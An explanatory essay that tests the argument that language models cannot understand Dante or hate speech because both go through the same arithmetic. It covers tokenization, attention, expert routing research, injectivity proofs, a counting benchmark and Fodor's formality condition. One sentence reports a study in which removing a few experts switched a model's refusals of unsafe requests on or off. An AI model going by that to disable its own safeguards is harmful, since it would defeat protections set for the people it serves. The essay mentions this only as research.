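# Dante, hate speech and the same arithmetic: does content-blind computation rule out machine understanding?

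## The argument, and how a language model turns text into numbers

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly calculating which fragment of text is likely to come next. Philosophers, engineers and literary scholars disagree about whether such a program understands any of the text it processes. According to a common argument, it understands neither a passage of Dante nor a passage of hate speech, because the computer holds both as arrays of numbers and puts them through the same arithmetic.

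Two short passages make the argument easier to examine. One is the first line of Dante's early fourteenth-century *Inferno*, *Nel mezzo del cammin di nostra vita* ("Midway upon the journey of our life" in Longfellow's translation). The other is an English sentence of about the same length, of the kind moderators delete. It names a religious minority, calls its members vermin and urges the reader to drive them out of town.

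### From text to numbers

A language model receives text as numbers rather than as letters or words. A smaller program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word, and replaces every token with its number from a fixed list. Developers usually make the list by byte-pair encoding, a procedure that Tim Smithers (2025) describes in *repetition vs intelligence*, a message to the digital humanities e-mail list Humanist. It starts from single characters. A program finds the neighbouring pairs that occur most often in a huge collection of text and joins them into new tokens (*t* and *h* into *th*, then *th* and *e* into *the*), continuing until the list reaches the size the developers want. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has a list of 50,257 tokens, and many later models have 100,000 or more.

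This procedure does not depend on what words mean. Some tokens are whole words, but many are not. Shoemaker, who prefers the term "textuality" to "language" here, gives "wa" and "##riated" as examples. Suppose a tokenizer has no single token for Dante's *cammin*, a poetic shortening of *cammino* ("path"), and splits it into *cam* and *min*. Suppose it also splits *vermin* in the hateful sentence into *ver* and *min*. Both passages would then contain the token *min*, with the same identifying number, although it comes from Dante's word for a path in one and from an insult in the other.

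The identifying number is only a label, so arithmetic on it would be pointless. The model uses it to look up a row in a large table, the embedding matrix. The row is a list of numbers, or vector, called the token's embedding. In GPT-3 each row has 12,288 numbers, so the whole table holds about 618 million. Cooper (2025), in a magazine article on why the chatbot Grok had begun to produce hateful posts, calls a language model a pile of matrices, "arrays of numbers", and compares the embedding matrix to a dictionary. The model does look up tokens as a reader looks up words, but the entry for *vita* contains only 12,288 numbers and no definition. People treated texts as points in a space before these models existed. *Inhuman Vectors*, by Sande and Troha, traces how word counts came to be used as coordinates, which made it possible to apply linear algebra to texts.

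The numbers in the table come from training. At the start they are random. A training program then runs the model on an enormous quantity of text, compares its forecast at each point with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the actual token would have received a higher probability. It does the same for all the other tables of numbers in the model. Together these trained numbers are the weights, and once training is over they stay the same for every text. (Smithers has the embeddings of GPT models come from GloVe, a separate procedure based on counting which tokens occur near each other. That is a mistake: the GPT models learn them along with the rest of their weights.)

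After the lookup, the vectors pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer changes every token's vector in two steps. In the attention step, the model compares the vector with those of the tokens before it and computes a score for each. It turns the scores into shares that add up to one by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If three earlier tokens score 3, 1 and 0, the powers are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the shares are roughly 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The model then combines numbers derived from the earlier tokens in those proportions and adds the result to the vector. In the feed-forward step, it multiplies the vector by a table of weights, pushes most of the negative results close to zero, multiplies by a second table and adds the outcome to the vector. The vector keeps the same length of 12,288 numbers through every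 layer, as IBM explains in a lay account of the model.

The numbers a model computes as it processes a text are called activations. Unlike the weights, they are specific to that text. For example, the token *min* starts as the same row of the embedding table in both passages. But in the first layer, attention mixes in numbers from *Nel*, *mezzo*, *del* and *cam* in Dante's line, and from the name of the minority and the syllable *ver* in the hateful sentence. The model also takes account of each token's position. By the end of that layer, the two copies of *min* have different vectors, which the next layer takes as input.

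After the final layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a score for every token on the list. It converts the scores into probabilities in the same way as before, so GPT-3 ends with 50,257 probabilities that add up to one. A separate routine picks a token and appends it to the text, and the whole calculation begins again. Smithers is right that the model itself produces the full set of probabilities, not a single prediction.

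Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, played a guessing game with his wife Mary that resembles what a language model does. According to The Hedgehog Review (2023), he would pick a book, hide the title and ask her to guess a passage letter by letter, with the space as a twenty-seventh symbol. When she guessed wrong, he told her the right letter and they went on. A language model also predicts what comes next, but it works with tokens and assigns a probability to every possible one. After *Nel mezzo del cammin di nostra*, nearly all the probability should go to *vita*. This is weak evidence of understanding, because the line appears in so many books and web pages that a model can have more or less memorised it. The rest of the poem is harder. Princeton University's *From Mexico City to medieval Italy*, an account of a student project from a few years ago, reports that even models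 of modern Italian did poorly on Dante's archaic Tuscan, and that the student needed months to train one that could parse it.

### The argument in four steps

With the machinery in view, the argument can take a stricter form:

1. At the level of arrays and arithmetic, the model processes both passages in the same way.
2. If so, their content makes no difference to the processing.
3. A system to whose processing content makes no difference does not understand content.
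4. So the model understands neither passage.

"Content" here means a text's subject and what the text says about it. Dante's line is about the middle of a life, and the other sentence calls a group of people vermin.

Step 3 is the least controversial. Someone who reacted the same way to a declaration of love and a parking ticket, regardless of their content, would not understand them. But step 3 states only a necessary condition, so a model could process text differently depending on its content and still not understand it. Refuting step 1 or 2 would therefore remove one reason to deny that the model understands, without giving a reason to think it does.

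It is not known who first paired Dante with hate speech to make this point. The closest published argument is in an essay by Halpern in The American Scholar of March 2020. Halpern argues that a computer only performs elementary operations on bits, and that programming commands that look like English mislead people, because they must be translated into the machine's own code before it can execute them. He adds that a person who can read Dante only in English translation does not understand Italian. The passage does not mention hate speech, and the comparison supports his argument less well than he needs, because a person who reads Dante in translation may still understand much of what Dante says. Translation into another code therefore does not by itself make content inaccessible.

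Somebody might choose this pair because readers feel the contrast at once. A weather report and a tax form would make the same logical point, since they too differ in content and go through the same arithmetic, but nobody is shocked that a computer treats them alike. Dante and hate speech also differ in beauty and moral worth, so treating them alike seems obtuse. This reaction can mislead, because finding a line beautiful or a sentence vile is more than grasping its meaning. A person might follow every word of the hateful sentence without feeling any revulsion. Step 3 concerns only content. If the argument persuades because the model lacks taste or conscience, it needs a further premise connecting these with understanding.

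### What "in the same way" can mean

The argument depends on an ambiguous phrase in step 1. The phrase can refer to the kind of operation, the weights, or the sequence of states the model goes through.

Both passages go through the same lookups, multiplications, additions and a few simple functions, and no line of the program checks whether the text is poetry and treats it differently. ByteByteGo's *Why AI Needs GPUs and TPUs*, a newsletter article on hardware, explains that neural networks have almost no branching and execute the same operations billions of times, which is why chips built for repetitive arithmetic suit them better than chips built for complicated decisions. With a text of 4,096 tokens, attention alone involves more than 16 million pairs of tokens, all handled by one rule. If step 1 refers only to the operations, it is true. Step 2 does not follow, because the result also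 depends on the numbers. A pocket calculator adds 2 and 2 by the same operations as 3 and 9, but the sums are different.

A model also uses the same trained weights for Dante and for hate speech. Some recent designs send different tokens through different blocks of weights, but the blocks all belong to one fixed set. Step 1 is therefore true of the weights too, or nearly so, but again very little follows from it. A person also uses the same brain to read both passages, and nobody concludes from this that the person can't tell them apart.

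Step 2 would follow immediately only if the model went through the same sequence of states for both passages. Every activation in every layer would then be identical, so no difference between the passages could affect the computation, and the model would have to continue both with the same probabilities. But in the process just described, the activations differ, because different tokens select different rows of the embedding table, and even the token that the passages share has a different vector after one layer.

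So step 1 is true on one reading, but only a different, false reading would support step 2. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anna Karenina, a Book Like Any Other* finds the same fault in the slogan that AI is "just linear algebra". The essay calls such statements "deepities", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's word for sentences with one reading that is true but trivial and another that would be important if it were not false or meaningless. It parodies the slogan by arguing that *Anna Karenina* is only ink on paper and hence a book like any other.

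A careful sceptic can accept all of this and reply that the states differ for the wrong reason. A machine that is sensitive to spelling will produce different numbers for any two strings of characters. A checksum, a short code used to detect errors in a file, also differs between Dante and hate speech, and nobody thinks that it responds to the content of either passage. This better version of the argument depends on whether the differences in activations follow differences in content or only differences in form. The published sceptics are closer to this version than to the numbered one.

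### The published sceptics

The general view is older than language models. NetFuture's *The Future Does Not Compute* said that meaning "is what computation is not", but immediately added that the two are not simple opposites.

The philosopher Sybille Krämer (2025), in *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?*, describes two extremes in how a chatbot might operate. It could be "meaning-blind", calculating probable sequences from statistics about tokens, or "meaning-sensitive", grasping what people mean much as a human does. She argues that chatbots are meaning-blind, and she regards this blindness as a "genuine productive force" that people have used for centuries to get correct results by temporarily setting interpretation aside. A pupil who does long multiplication on paper follows rules for making and changing marks, and need not think about what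 the numbers stand for or know why the method works. Merchants and scholars calculated with the sign for zero long before logicians had a satisfactory interpretation of it. Leibniz noticed that the same algebraic equations can describe figures, numbers or concepts.

According to Krämer, language models extend this habit to ordinary prose. They turn what works as meaning among people into calculable distances between points. Her example is the German word *Bank*, which can mean a financial institution or a park bench. If *Kredit* and *Kunde* ("credit", "customer") appear nearby, the calculation moves towards the institution; if words for trees and a pond appear, it moves towards the bench. She stresses that these spatial relations correlate with relations of meaning but do not cause them.

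That example fits poorly with step 2, because a process that treats the same string differently depending on which of its two senses is meant does something a checksum does not. Krämer would answer that the neighbouring words alone account for the difference and that interpretation remains with the human reader. Still, her conclusion is milder than the slogan of meaning-blindness suggests. She holds that chatbots do not understand human language and have no access to the world outside text, but near the end she counts language models among software that develops "non-human forms of meaning, understanding, cognition, and intelligence". Citing her for step 4 without that sentence would leave out part of her view.

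Landgrebe and Smith (2023) make no such concession in *Why machines do not understand*. They are replying to Anders Søgaard, who had argued that language models possess "inferential semantics", a grasp of how words and sentences relate to one another, and that with sensors they could also acquire "referential semantics", which ties words to things. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the machine applies "a gigantically long equation" to its inputs, with parameters fixed by samples of text, and that none of this is understanding. Their main argument is that writing a sentence down cuts its immediate connection with what the speaker meant. Only a trace of that intention survives, in the relations between the symbols, and this trace is what a model captures. They conclude that what Søgaard calls inferential semantics is, in a machine, only syntax, and they compare calling it semantics to defining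 flight as "moving in the air" and then jumping up and down.

They concede that a model can encode synonymy, family relationships and fields of related words such as the names of trees, and that it can translate and classify. They don't count any of this as semantics, because statistical methods can do all of it without semantics. So their position would stand even if a program reliably flagged the hateful sentence and let Dante through, or if the activations were shown to vary with the content. Their case really depends on the claim that meaning requires intentions, which they think machines cannot have, and on John Searle's view that a computer only manipulates symbols (the view behind his Chinese room thought experiment), rather than on steps 1 and 2. The gigantic equation gives a reader who rejects the claim about intentions little reason to accept their conclusion.

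Some sceptics deny that a language model deals with words at all. In January 2025, Gabriel Egan wrote on Humanist that two things can work alike without being built alike, as the wings of birds and aeroplanes show. He added that people understand the principles by which they build language models but hardly understand the results, since they cannot point to where a model stores its knowledge that Paris is the capital of France. Smithers (2025), in *AI, poetry and readers*, replied that a model stores no such knowledge, and that matrix arithmetic is all one needs to know to understand how these systems work. Smithers argued that ChatGPT generates sequences of tokens ("It does not generate words!"), and that they seem to be about something only because the reader interprets them that way.

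Egan and Rovira (2025) took opposite sides in the same thread the next day. James Rovira argued that "human words do not exist for computer systems" except when a screen displays them, because the machine works in high and low voltages that it converts into numbers. He contrasted this with a brain, which belongs to a body whose senses it cannot switch off. Egan replied to Smithers with the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Its inventor, John Conway, knew the rules perfectly but did not foresee that some starting patterns would amount to a working computer, able to run the Game of Life itself. Egan also thought that a machine fails to produce words only if one defines a word as something of human origin.

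Smithers did not quite adopt that definition. Four days later he wrote that something is a word only if something capable of reading can read it, and that ChatGPT does no reading. He also denied that he reserved understanding for human beings. Artificial light is real light, he argued, whereas an artificial flower only resembles a flower, and he complained that present systems are like the flower. He added that being surprised by a machine does not mean being ignorant of how it works. This last point is fair, and it weakens Egan's use of Conway. But his remark about words shows that there are none in the model only if we assume that the model is not a reader, which is the point in dispute.

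His longer message in July offers more to argue with. Letters stand for sounds rather than pieces of meaning, and tokens are bits of spelling chosen by frequency, so he asks how meaning could enter. He is unimpressed by the popular demonstration that the vector for *king*, minus *man*, plus *woman*, lands near *queen*. He reasonably objects that one well-chosen success proves little unless somebody also publishes the failures. But he also requires a genuine representation to preserve meaning at every step, without exception. By that standard, a thermometer that reads two degrees high would not represent the temperature. The possibility of error is usually considered a mark of representation, because a state that could never be wrong would hardly be about anything. His detailed account also covers little beyond the model's initial stages, the tokens and their embeddings. At that point *min*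 is still the same list of numbers in Dante's line and in the hateful sentence, because the layers that distinguish the two uses have not yet run.

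## What is the same and what differs when a model processes two texts

The claim that Dante and hate speech go through the same arithmetic is easiest to check in a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token. Nearly all the weights are in matrices that the model multiplies by a vector. The model multiplies each weight by one number from the vector and adds the product to a running total. This takes two operations per weight, so a model with 7 billion weights performs about 14 billion operations per token. If Dante's line and the hateful sentence are both 12 tokens long, the model performs about 168 billion operations on each.

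This estimate counts the embedding table, which the model only looks up, and leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, whose number grows with the length of the text. None of these amounts depends on what the text means, and wording affects the total only through the number of tokens. Fourteenth-century Italian is rare in the collections from which developers build their token lists, so Dante's line, like a tax form in the same Tuscan, probably splits into more tokens than an English sentence with as many letters and therefore takes more computation.

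A network small enough to work through by hand can perform the same number of operations on two phrases and produce different results. Suppose it represents four words as vectors of two numbers: *love* is (1, 0), *stars* is (0, 1), *hate* is (−1, 0) and *them* is (0, −1). To process a two-word phrase, the network adds the word vectors, multiplies the sum by the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and sets any negative result to zero. For "love stars", the sum is (1, 1). The first row gives 1 + 1 = 2 and the second gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the result is (2, 0). For "hate them", the sum is (−1, −1) and the rows give −2 and 0. Setting the negative number to zero gives (0, 0). Each phrase takes four multiplications, four additions (two to add the word vectors, two inside the matrix multiplication) and two comparisons with zero.

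| Phrase | Sum of the vectors | After the matrix | Negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| love stars | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| love them | (1, −1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| hate stars | (−1, 1) | (0, −2) | (0, 0) |
| hate them | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |

The same operations, with the same matrix, give different results for "love stars" and "hate them" but the same result for "hate stars" and "hate them". The last two phrases still differ after the matrix is applied, but the final step removes the difference. Counting the operations would not reveal either outcome. The example also doesn't show whether (2, 0) means anything, since the vectors are arbitrary and swapping those of *love* and *hate* would change which phrases end at zero.

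Each of the two numbers from the matrix is the output of a unit, and a unit is active if its number is above zero. "Love stars" activates the first unit and "hate them" activates neither. The feed-forward step of a large model has thousands of units in every layer, and different texts activate different ones. An inactive unit usually saves no work in a dense model, because the chip still multiplies by zero.

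Attention also makes some of the numbers the model multiplies by depend on the text. The model uses the same weights and the same rule to calculate attention shares for every text, but the scores differ between texts, and so do the resulting shares, which become multipliers in the next step. In one sentence a token may take nine tenths of its mixture from the word before it, and in another it may draw evenly on ten earlier tokens.

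The amount of computation can also change once the model starts to write, because every new token requires another pass through the layers. Reasoning models write out long intermediate working before they answer, and they stop when they generate a token that marks the end. The activations determine how probable that token is. For a model of 7 billion weights, 200 tokens of working take about 2.8 trillion operations and 20,000 tokens take about 280 trillion. If such a model were asked to translate Dante's line and to decide whether the other sentence breaks a moderation rule, it might use a hundred times as many operations on one task as on the other, though each pass would follow the same steps.

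### Which weights a token meets

In a mixture-of-experts model, even the weights in use can vary from token to token. Each layer has many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small table of weights called the router. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The router multiplies the token's current vector by its table to get one score per expert. The model keeps the few experts with the highest scores, converts those scores into shares that add up to one, and combines the experts' outputs in those proportions.

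Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight of them for each token, which allows about 1.4 trillion different selections per layer. Because the model always uses eight, the number of operations per token stays the same, but the weights used in those operations change.

So step 1 of the argument is false for these models if "in the same way" means "with the same weights". How much this matters depends on what the router responds to. If it sent poetry to one expert and abuse to another, a text's content would affect which expert processed it. If it responded only to the token, the *min* of *cammin* and the *min* of *vermin* would always reach the same experts. Researchers have reported results of both kinds.

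Most of the early evidence came from counting how often the router selects each expert on texts labelled "code", "academic" and so on. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) recall in *RouterInterp* that the developers of Mixtral, a well-known open model, were surprised to find no "obvious patterns" by topic. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *SAE Interprets MoE* that such counts rely on coarse labels that the researcher chooses in advance. The labels apply to whole documents, although the router selects experts for each token and a mathematics problem may consist mostly of a story. They also object that an expert can be among the eight selected and still contribute almost nothing.

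Both groups used sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many of the features have a recognisable theme, such as "Java import statements". Zhuo and colleagues trained one with about a million features on the output of each of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because that output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, they could divide each feature's activation exactly among the experts. In layer 30, the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51 per cent of its activation on average, although the largest share the router assigned to any expert averaged 23 per cent.

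Zhuo and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 describe up to 2,000 features for each expert. For one expert, 86.7 per cent of the descriptions concerned Java programming, compared with 1.9 per cent in a sample from the other experts. Another specialised in geometry. But not every expert had a single subject, and a third expert combined algorithms with exercise and health. Of the 128 experts in the layer, 28 dealt mainly with computing, 20 with mathematics and reasoning, and 36 with things like punctuation, document structure and names. Only one expert's label mentioned art, alongside animals. The researchers suspect that this reflects the training data, whose composition Alibaba has not published. They studied only one model, and another language model did all the labelling.

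Their results also suggest that a model's processing depends on a token's context as well as the token itself. One feature responds to the sign "<=" only where it controls the loop of a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list.

Lasy and colleagues studied the router's choices rather than the experts' output in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the smaller OLMoE-1B-7B. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and counted how many of about 50 groups of related meaning these fell into. The features of an expert with a single topic would all fall into one group, while features picked at random would fall into about 17. The average was 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, so a typical expert has some thematic unity but mostly serves unrelated purposes. One expert responds both to a type of instruction in the programming language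 C and to herbs and spices.

They also tested how well a second model could predict from a written description when an expert would be selected. Descriptions based on features scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a list of the expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30. Always answering "selected" would have scored 0.26. The token alone is thus a poor predictor of which experts are selected, although the feature-based descriptions also leave a lot unexplained.

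Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) explain in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that a router only multiplies a vector by a table, so tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts, and any specialisation comes from the vectors. They confirmed this in five models. Since attention has already mixed the context into a token's vector, the two copies of *min* could go to different experts from the first layer on, but they need not. Wang and colleagues also found that deeper layers use nearly identical experts for unrelated inputs, especially in reasoning models, and *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that stays the same across subjects. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) report in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts in the deep layers may process tokens from any subject and consistently make particular output tokens more likely.

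So Dante's line and the hateful sentence may share most of their experts in the later layers, and different experts in the earlier layers would not show that the routing depended on one being poetry and the other abuse. Lasy and colleagues mention studies in which some experts were used more often for particular languages, so an Italian line and an English sentence are a poor pair for an experiment on routing. They also mention a study in which removing a few experts reliably switched a model's refusals of unsafe requests on or off. They point out that this shows those experts take part in refusing, but not what else they do.

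### Can two texts end in the same state?

In the toy network, two different phrases ended in the same state. A real model might also produce the same final vector for Dante's line and the hateful sentence, because several of its operations discard information. These include setting negative numbers to zero and normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size.

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, language models are injective with probability one. This means that any two different sequences of tokens, up to some maximum length, give different vectors at the last token after the final layer.

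The proof treats the squared distance between two different texts' final vectors as a function of the model's weights. The texts collide where this distance is zero. If all the model's components are real-analytic (roughly, so smooth that their behaviour in one small region determines it everywhere), the distance is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, just as a curve on paper has no area. The distance is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two texts, for instance by making the last token attend almost entirely to the first place where the texts differ. The number of possible pairs is finite, so the set of weights that make any pair collide also has no volume. Weights drawn at random therefore give different texts different final vectors with probability one.

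That covers a model before training. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a step of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting the weights in training, can stretch or bend the space of possible weights but cannot flatten a region with volume into a set with zero volume. So after any finite number of steps, the weights still avoid the values that cause collisions.

The result assumes that the starting weights come from a continuous distribution, that the step sizes lie between 0 and 1, and that the functions inside the model are smooth. GELU is smooth, but the abrupt cut-off at zero that it commonly replaces is not. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to every layer, but its formal scope also excludes the cut-off, along with training at low numerical precision. Anyone can still produce a collision deliberately by giving two tokens the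 same embedding.

The proof also assumes numbers with unlimited precision, whereas computers round. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has a final vector of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, the vector holds 65,536 bits, while specifying one token from the model's list of some 128,000 takes about 17. Texts longer than about 3,900 tokens thus outnumber the possible vectors. The model accepts much longer texts, so some of them must produce the same vector. This has no bearing on two short passages, but the theorem cannot hold without exception on a real machine.

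In practice, collisions are hard to find. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, other web pages and collections, and computer code, and compared the final vectors of every pair, about 5 billion pairs per model. They counted any distance below one millionth as a collision and found none in six models. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They also took the ten texts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions. They report over 343 billion pairs per model for this second search, which fits the large token list of Google's Gemma but is too many for GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens. Von Strauss found no collisions in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits, which leaves only 16 possible values per number,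 produced a few.

If different texts leave different traces, it should be possible to recover a text from its trace. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with a procedure called SipIt, which needs the vectors for every position in one layer. It tries tokens for the first position until the model produces the observed vector, keeps that token and moves to the next position. Once it had recovered *Nel mezzo del cammin di nostra*, it would try continuations until *vita* matched. On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average, while trying tokens in random order took over an hour. Recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they do not offer an efficient method.

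*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) argues that language models are not strictly invertible, only invertible for restricted inputs. The two positions are compatible because, although a layer can map countless different vectors to the same output, as the toy network does, actual texts correspond to only finitely many of the possible vectors, and those stay distinct.

### What a hash function can do

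This refutes the literal reading of step 1, on which the model goes through the same states for both passages, but it doesn't show that the model understands either of them. The theorem also holds for an untrained network with random weights, which writes gibberish but still has different final vectors for Dante and for hate speech. SipIt also perfectly recovered random strings of tokens, which made up a tenth of the texts it recovered.

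A cryptographic hash function, which involves no neural network, also shows that a process can distinguish texts without understanding them. SHA-256, which programmers use to check that nobody has altered a file, turns a text of practically any length into 256 bits by a fixed series of simple operations. There are more texts than possible results, so some texts must share a result, but nobody has published such a pair. Adding a comma to Dante's line changes about half the bits. Somebody who had the hash of every opening stretch of a text (the first token, the first two, and so on) could even recover the whole text as SipIt does, by trying one token after another.

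A language model may still differ from a hash function in a way that matters. Hash functions are designed to scatter similar texts at random, whereas a model might place texts with similar meanings close together. Injectivity doesn't establish whether it does, because it concerns only whether the points are distinct. In the newsletter essay *Inside the Language Machine*, Evans-Greenwood goes further than the theorem allows when he takes it to mean that the model can "reconstruct meaning from geometry". His example is that "cat" with a full stop lands in a different place from "cat" without one, but the two also have different hashes.

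Perfect distinctness seems undesirable in one respect, because understanding involves ignoring some differences as well as noticing others. A reader who understands Dante's line can see that Longfellow's translation says much the same, and treats the two alike for many purposes.

### Counting cities and counting chemicals

For some tasks, content should make no difference. A list of ten items has ten items whether they are cities or chemicals. Krämer's pupil benefits from this indifference, doing long multiplication without thinking about what the numbers stand for. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) tested whether language models are also indifferent to content in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*.

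In their benchmark, WhatCounts, a model has to count the items in a list separated by vertical bars. It must include every item, and none appears twice. The items are addresses, chemical names, cities, people's full names, phone numbers or symbols such as emojis, and each list has between 7 and 650 of them. Ríos-García and colleagues tested four models from late 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. For each model, they subtracted its accuracy on the kind of item it counted worst from its accuracy on the kind it counted best.

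The paper reports that accuracy varies by over 40 percentage points depending only on what the model counts. This is true of o3, which has a gap of 41 points, but the gaps for the other three models, worked out from the published comparisons, are about 24, 14 and 6 points.

| Model | Gap in the basic task | Gap when the prompt names the separator | Gap when each item has its own tags |
|---|---|---|---|
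| o3 | 41.2 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.7 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

Judging by the decimals, there were 80 lists for each kind of item, so Kimi's gap of 6 points is five lists. If every answer had a 50% chance of being right, chance alone would make the best and worst of six kinds differ by about 14 points on average, though the difference would be smaller if the short lists were easy and the long ones nearly impossible. DeepSeek's and Kimi's gaps may therefore be noise. o3's gap is far too large to be noise, and Claude's probably is too.

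Several controls were meant to exclude explanations other than meaning. Some tested whether the models could tell where an item ends. Naming the separator made no real difference to o3 or Claude, and neither did putting tags around every item. When the models had to add the tags themselves, all except o3 did this better than they counted. More "reasoning effort" widened o3's gap but barely changed its accuracy. A tool for running Python code made the three models tested with it more accurate but also widened their gaps, even though a line or two of code can count such a list exactly.

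The control for length is less convincing. A chemical name takes 41 tokens on average and a city about 3, so a list of chemicals is far longer than a list of equally many cities. Ríos-García and colleagues also compared lists with equal numbers of tokens. All the gaps were then above 25 points, and they were larger than before for every model but o3. But at 10,000 tokens, a list holds about 240 chemicals or well over 2,000 cities. Matching the lists for length therefore makes the number of items to count very different, and that difference may explain why the gaps grew.

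Another control scrambled the tokens inside each item, turning a city's name into a nonsense string with the same tokens. Results changed substantially, especially for the stronger model, and Ríos-García and colleagues take this as evidence that meaning affects counting. But scrambling may also make it harder for the models to tell what the items are. When the prompt named the separator, the models did about as well on scrambled lists as on intact ones. In an appendix, the researchers conclude from this that models learn the distribution of tokens "rather than the meaning of those tokens", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title.

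The study shows a failure to abstract, at least in o3 and Claude, because their answers depend on something about the items other than how many there are. More than half of the models' wrong answers were multiples of ten, which looks more like estimating than counting. But the study does not show that the models respond to meaning. Cities and chemicals also differ in spelling, length and typical token sequences, so a system sensitive only to form could produce the same gaps.

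The gaps are also unstable. Ríos-García and colleagues compared versions of an older model, Tulu-2-13B, after further training on 60,000 examples unrelated to counting. In one version, accuracy on phone numbers rose from 20 to 30 per cent, while accuracy on addresses fell from 16 to 9 per cent. Such training seems unlikely to change how the model interprets phone numbers or addresses, so the shifts probably have another cause, possibly chance.

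WhatCounts is therefore weak evidence against step 2, the claim that content makes no difference to the processing. It doesn't support step 2 either, since what the items are might affect a model's processing even when it is irrelevant to the task. A better test would keep the items the same and change only what they stand for. Florence, Sofia, Charlotte and Victoria are both cities and women's names. If a model counted such a list once as cities and once as names, and its accuracy consistently differed, the spelling of the items could not be the reason.

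## Whether computation takes any account of meaning

According to step 2, if a model processes two texts in the same way, their content makes no difference to the processing. Philosophers were arguing about a version of this claim decades before language models existed, because many of them thought the human mind is a kind of computer. If thinking is computation and meaning makes no difference to computation, it is hard to see how people act sensibly on what they read.

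### Fodor's formality condition

Jerry Fodor gave the claim its best-known form in *Methodological solipsism considered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology* (1980), which John Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*, a collection on artificial intelligence and the mind. Fodor combined the representational and computational theories of mind. On the first, to think that Marvin is melancholy is to stand in a certain relation to an inner representation with that content. The second adds the formality condition, which is that mental processes have access only to the formal properties of representations. Formal properties are those that are not semantic, so they exclude truth, reference and meaning. Fodor admits that he can't define the idea more exactly and uses the metaphor that formal operations respond to the "shapes" of representations. These operations need not involve grammar, since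 rotating a mental image is also a formal operation.

A language model meets this condition easily, since no step of its arithmetic refers to what a text is about.

Fodor drew sceptical conclusions about the computers of his day. Suppose somebody asks a machine which National League pitcher has had the most wins since Dizzy Dean, and it prints that Robin Roberts won 28. Fodor denies that the machine has referred to Roberts. The programmer may interpret the printout as a statement about him, but the machine has no access to that interpretation. Fodor's other example is a program by Terry Winograd that discussed a set of nonexistent blocks and simulated moving them on request. Winograd had arranged the machine's memory as it would have been if the blocks existed so, as Fodor puts it, all the program's beliefs were false. This made no difference to how it ran.

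So far Fodor seems to support the argument about Dante, but he applies the formality condition to people as well. When Fodor thinks that Roberts won 28, he is thinking about Roberts. He doubts that formal operations could account for this, so he looks for the explanation in how he and Roberts are causally situated in the world. Denying that mental operations have access to semantic properties, he writes, "is not to deny that mental representations have semantic properties".

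Someone who accepts Fodor's theory can still say that a language model does not understand Dante, since it lacks the right connections with the world. But they cannot base this on the model's content-blind steps, because on Fodor's theory a human reader of Dante takes content-blind steps too. Fodor may be wrong, and a sceptic who thinks that brains do not compute can reject his theory. The argument against machine understanding then depends on a claim about brains that is not stated in any of its four steps.

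Fodor also explains how thoughts with different contents can have different effects if processes respond only to form. He says that two thoughts differ in content only if their representations differ in form. For example, Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta, who is his mother. "Jocasta" and "my mother" refer to the same woman, but they are different representations, so they lead him to behave very differently. Fodor says that form matches content "plus or minus a bit", and the exceptions matter. He returned to the problem in *The Elm and the Expert*, where, according to *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton, 1997), he tried to reconcile computation with the view that content consists only of causal or lawlike relations between brain states and the world.

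### Rules that keep step with meaning

A process can draw conclusions that follow from sentences without using their meaning. Suppose a program keeps a list of sentences and adds Q whenever the list contains both "if P then Q" and P. Given "if Dante wrote the *Inferno* then Dante wrote in Italian" and "Dante wrote the *Inferno*", it matches the strings of characters and adds "Dante wrote in Italian". It would also add "blop" if given "if blip then blop" and "blip".

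The rule that infers Q from "if P then Q" and P depends only on the shapes of the sentences, yet it never leads from truths to a falsehood. In elementary logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So when P and "if P then Q" are both true, Q must be true, whatever the sentences are about.

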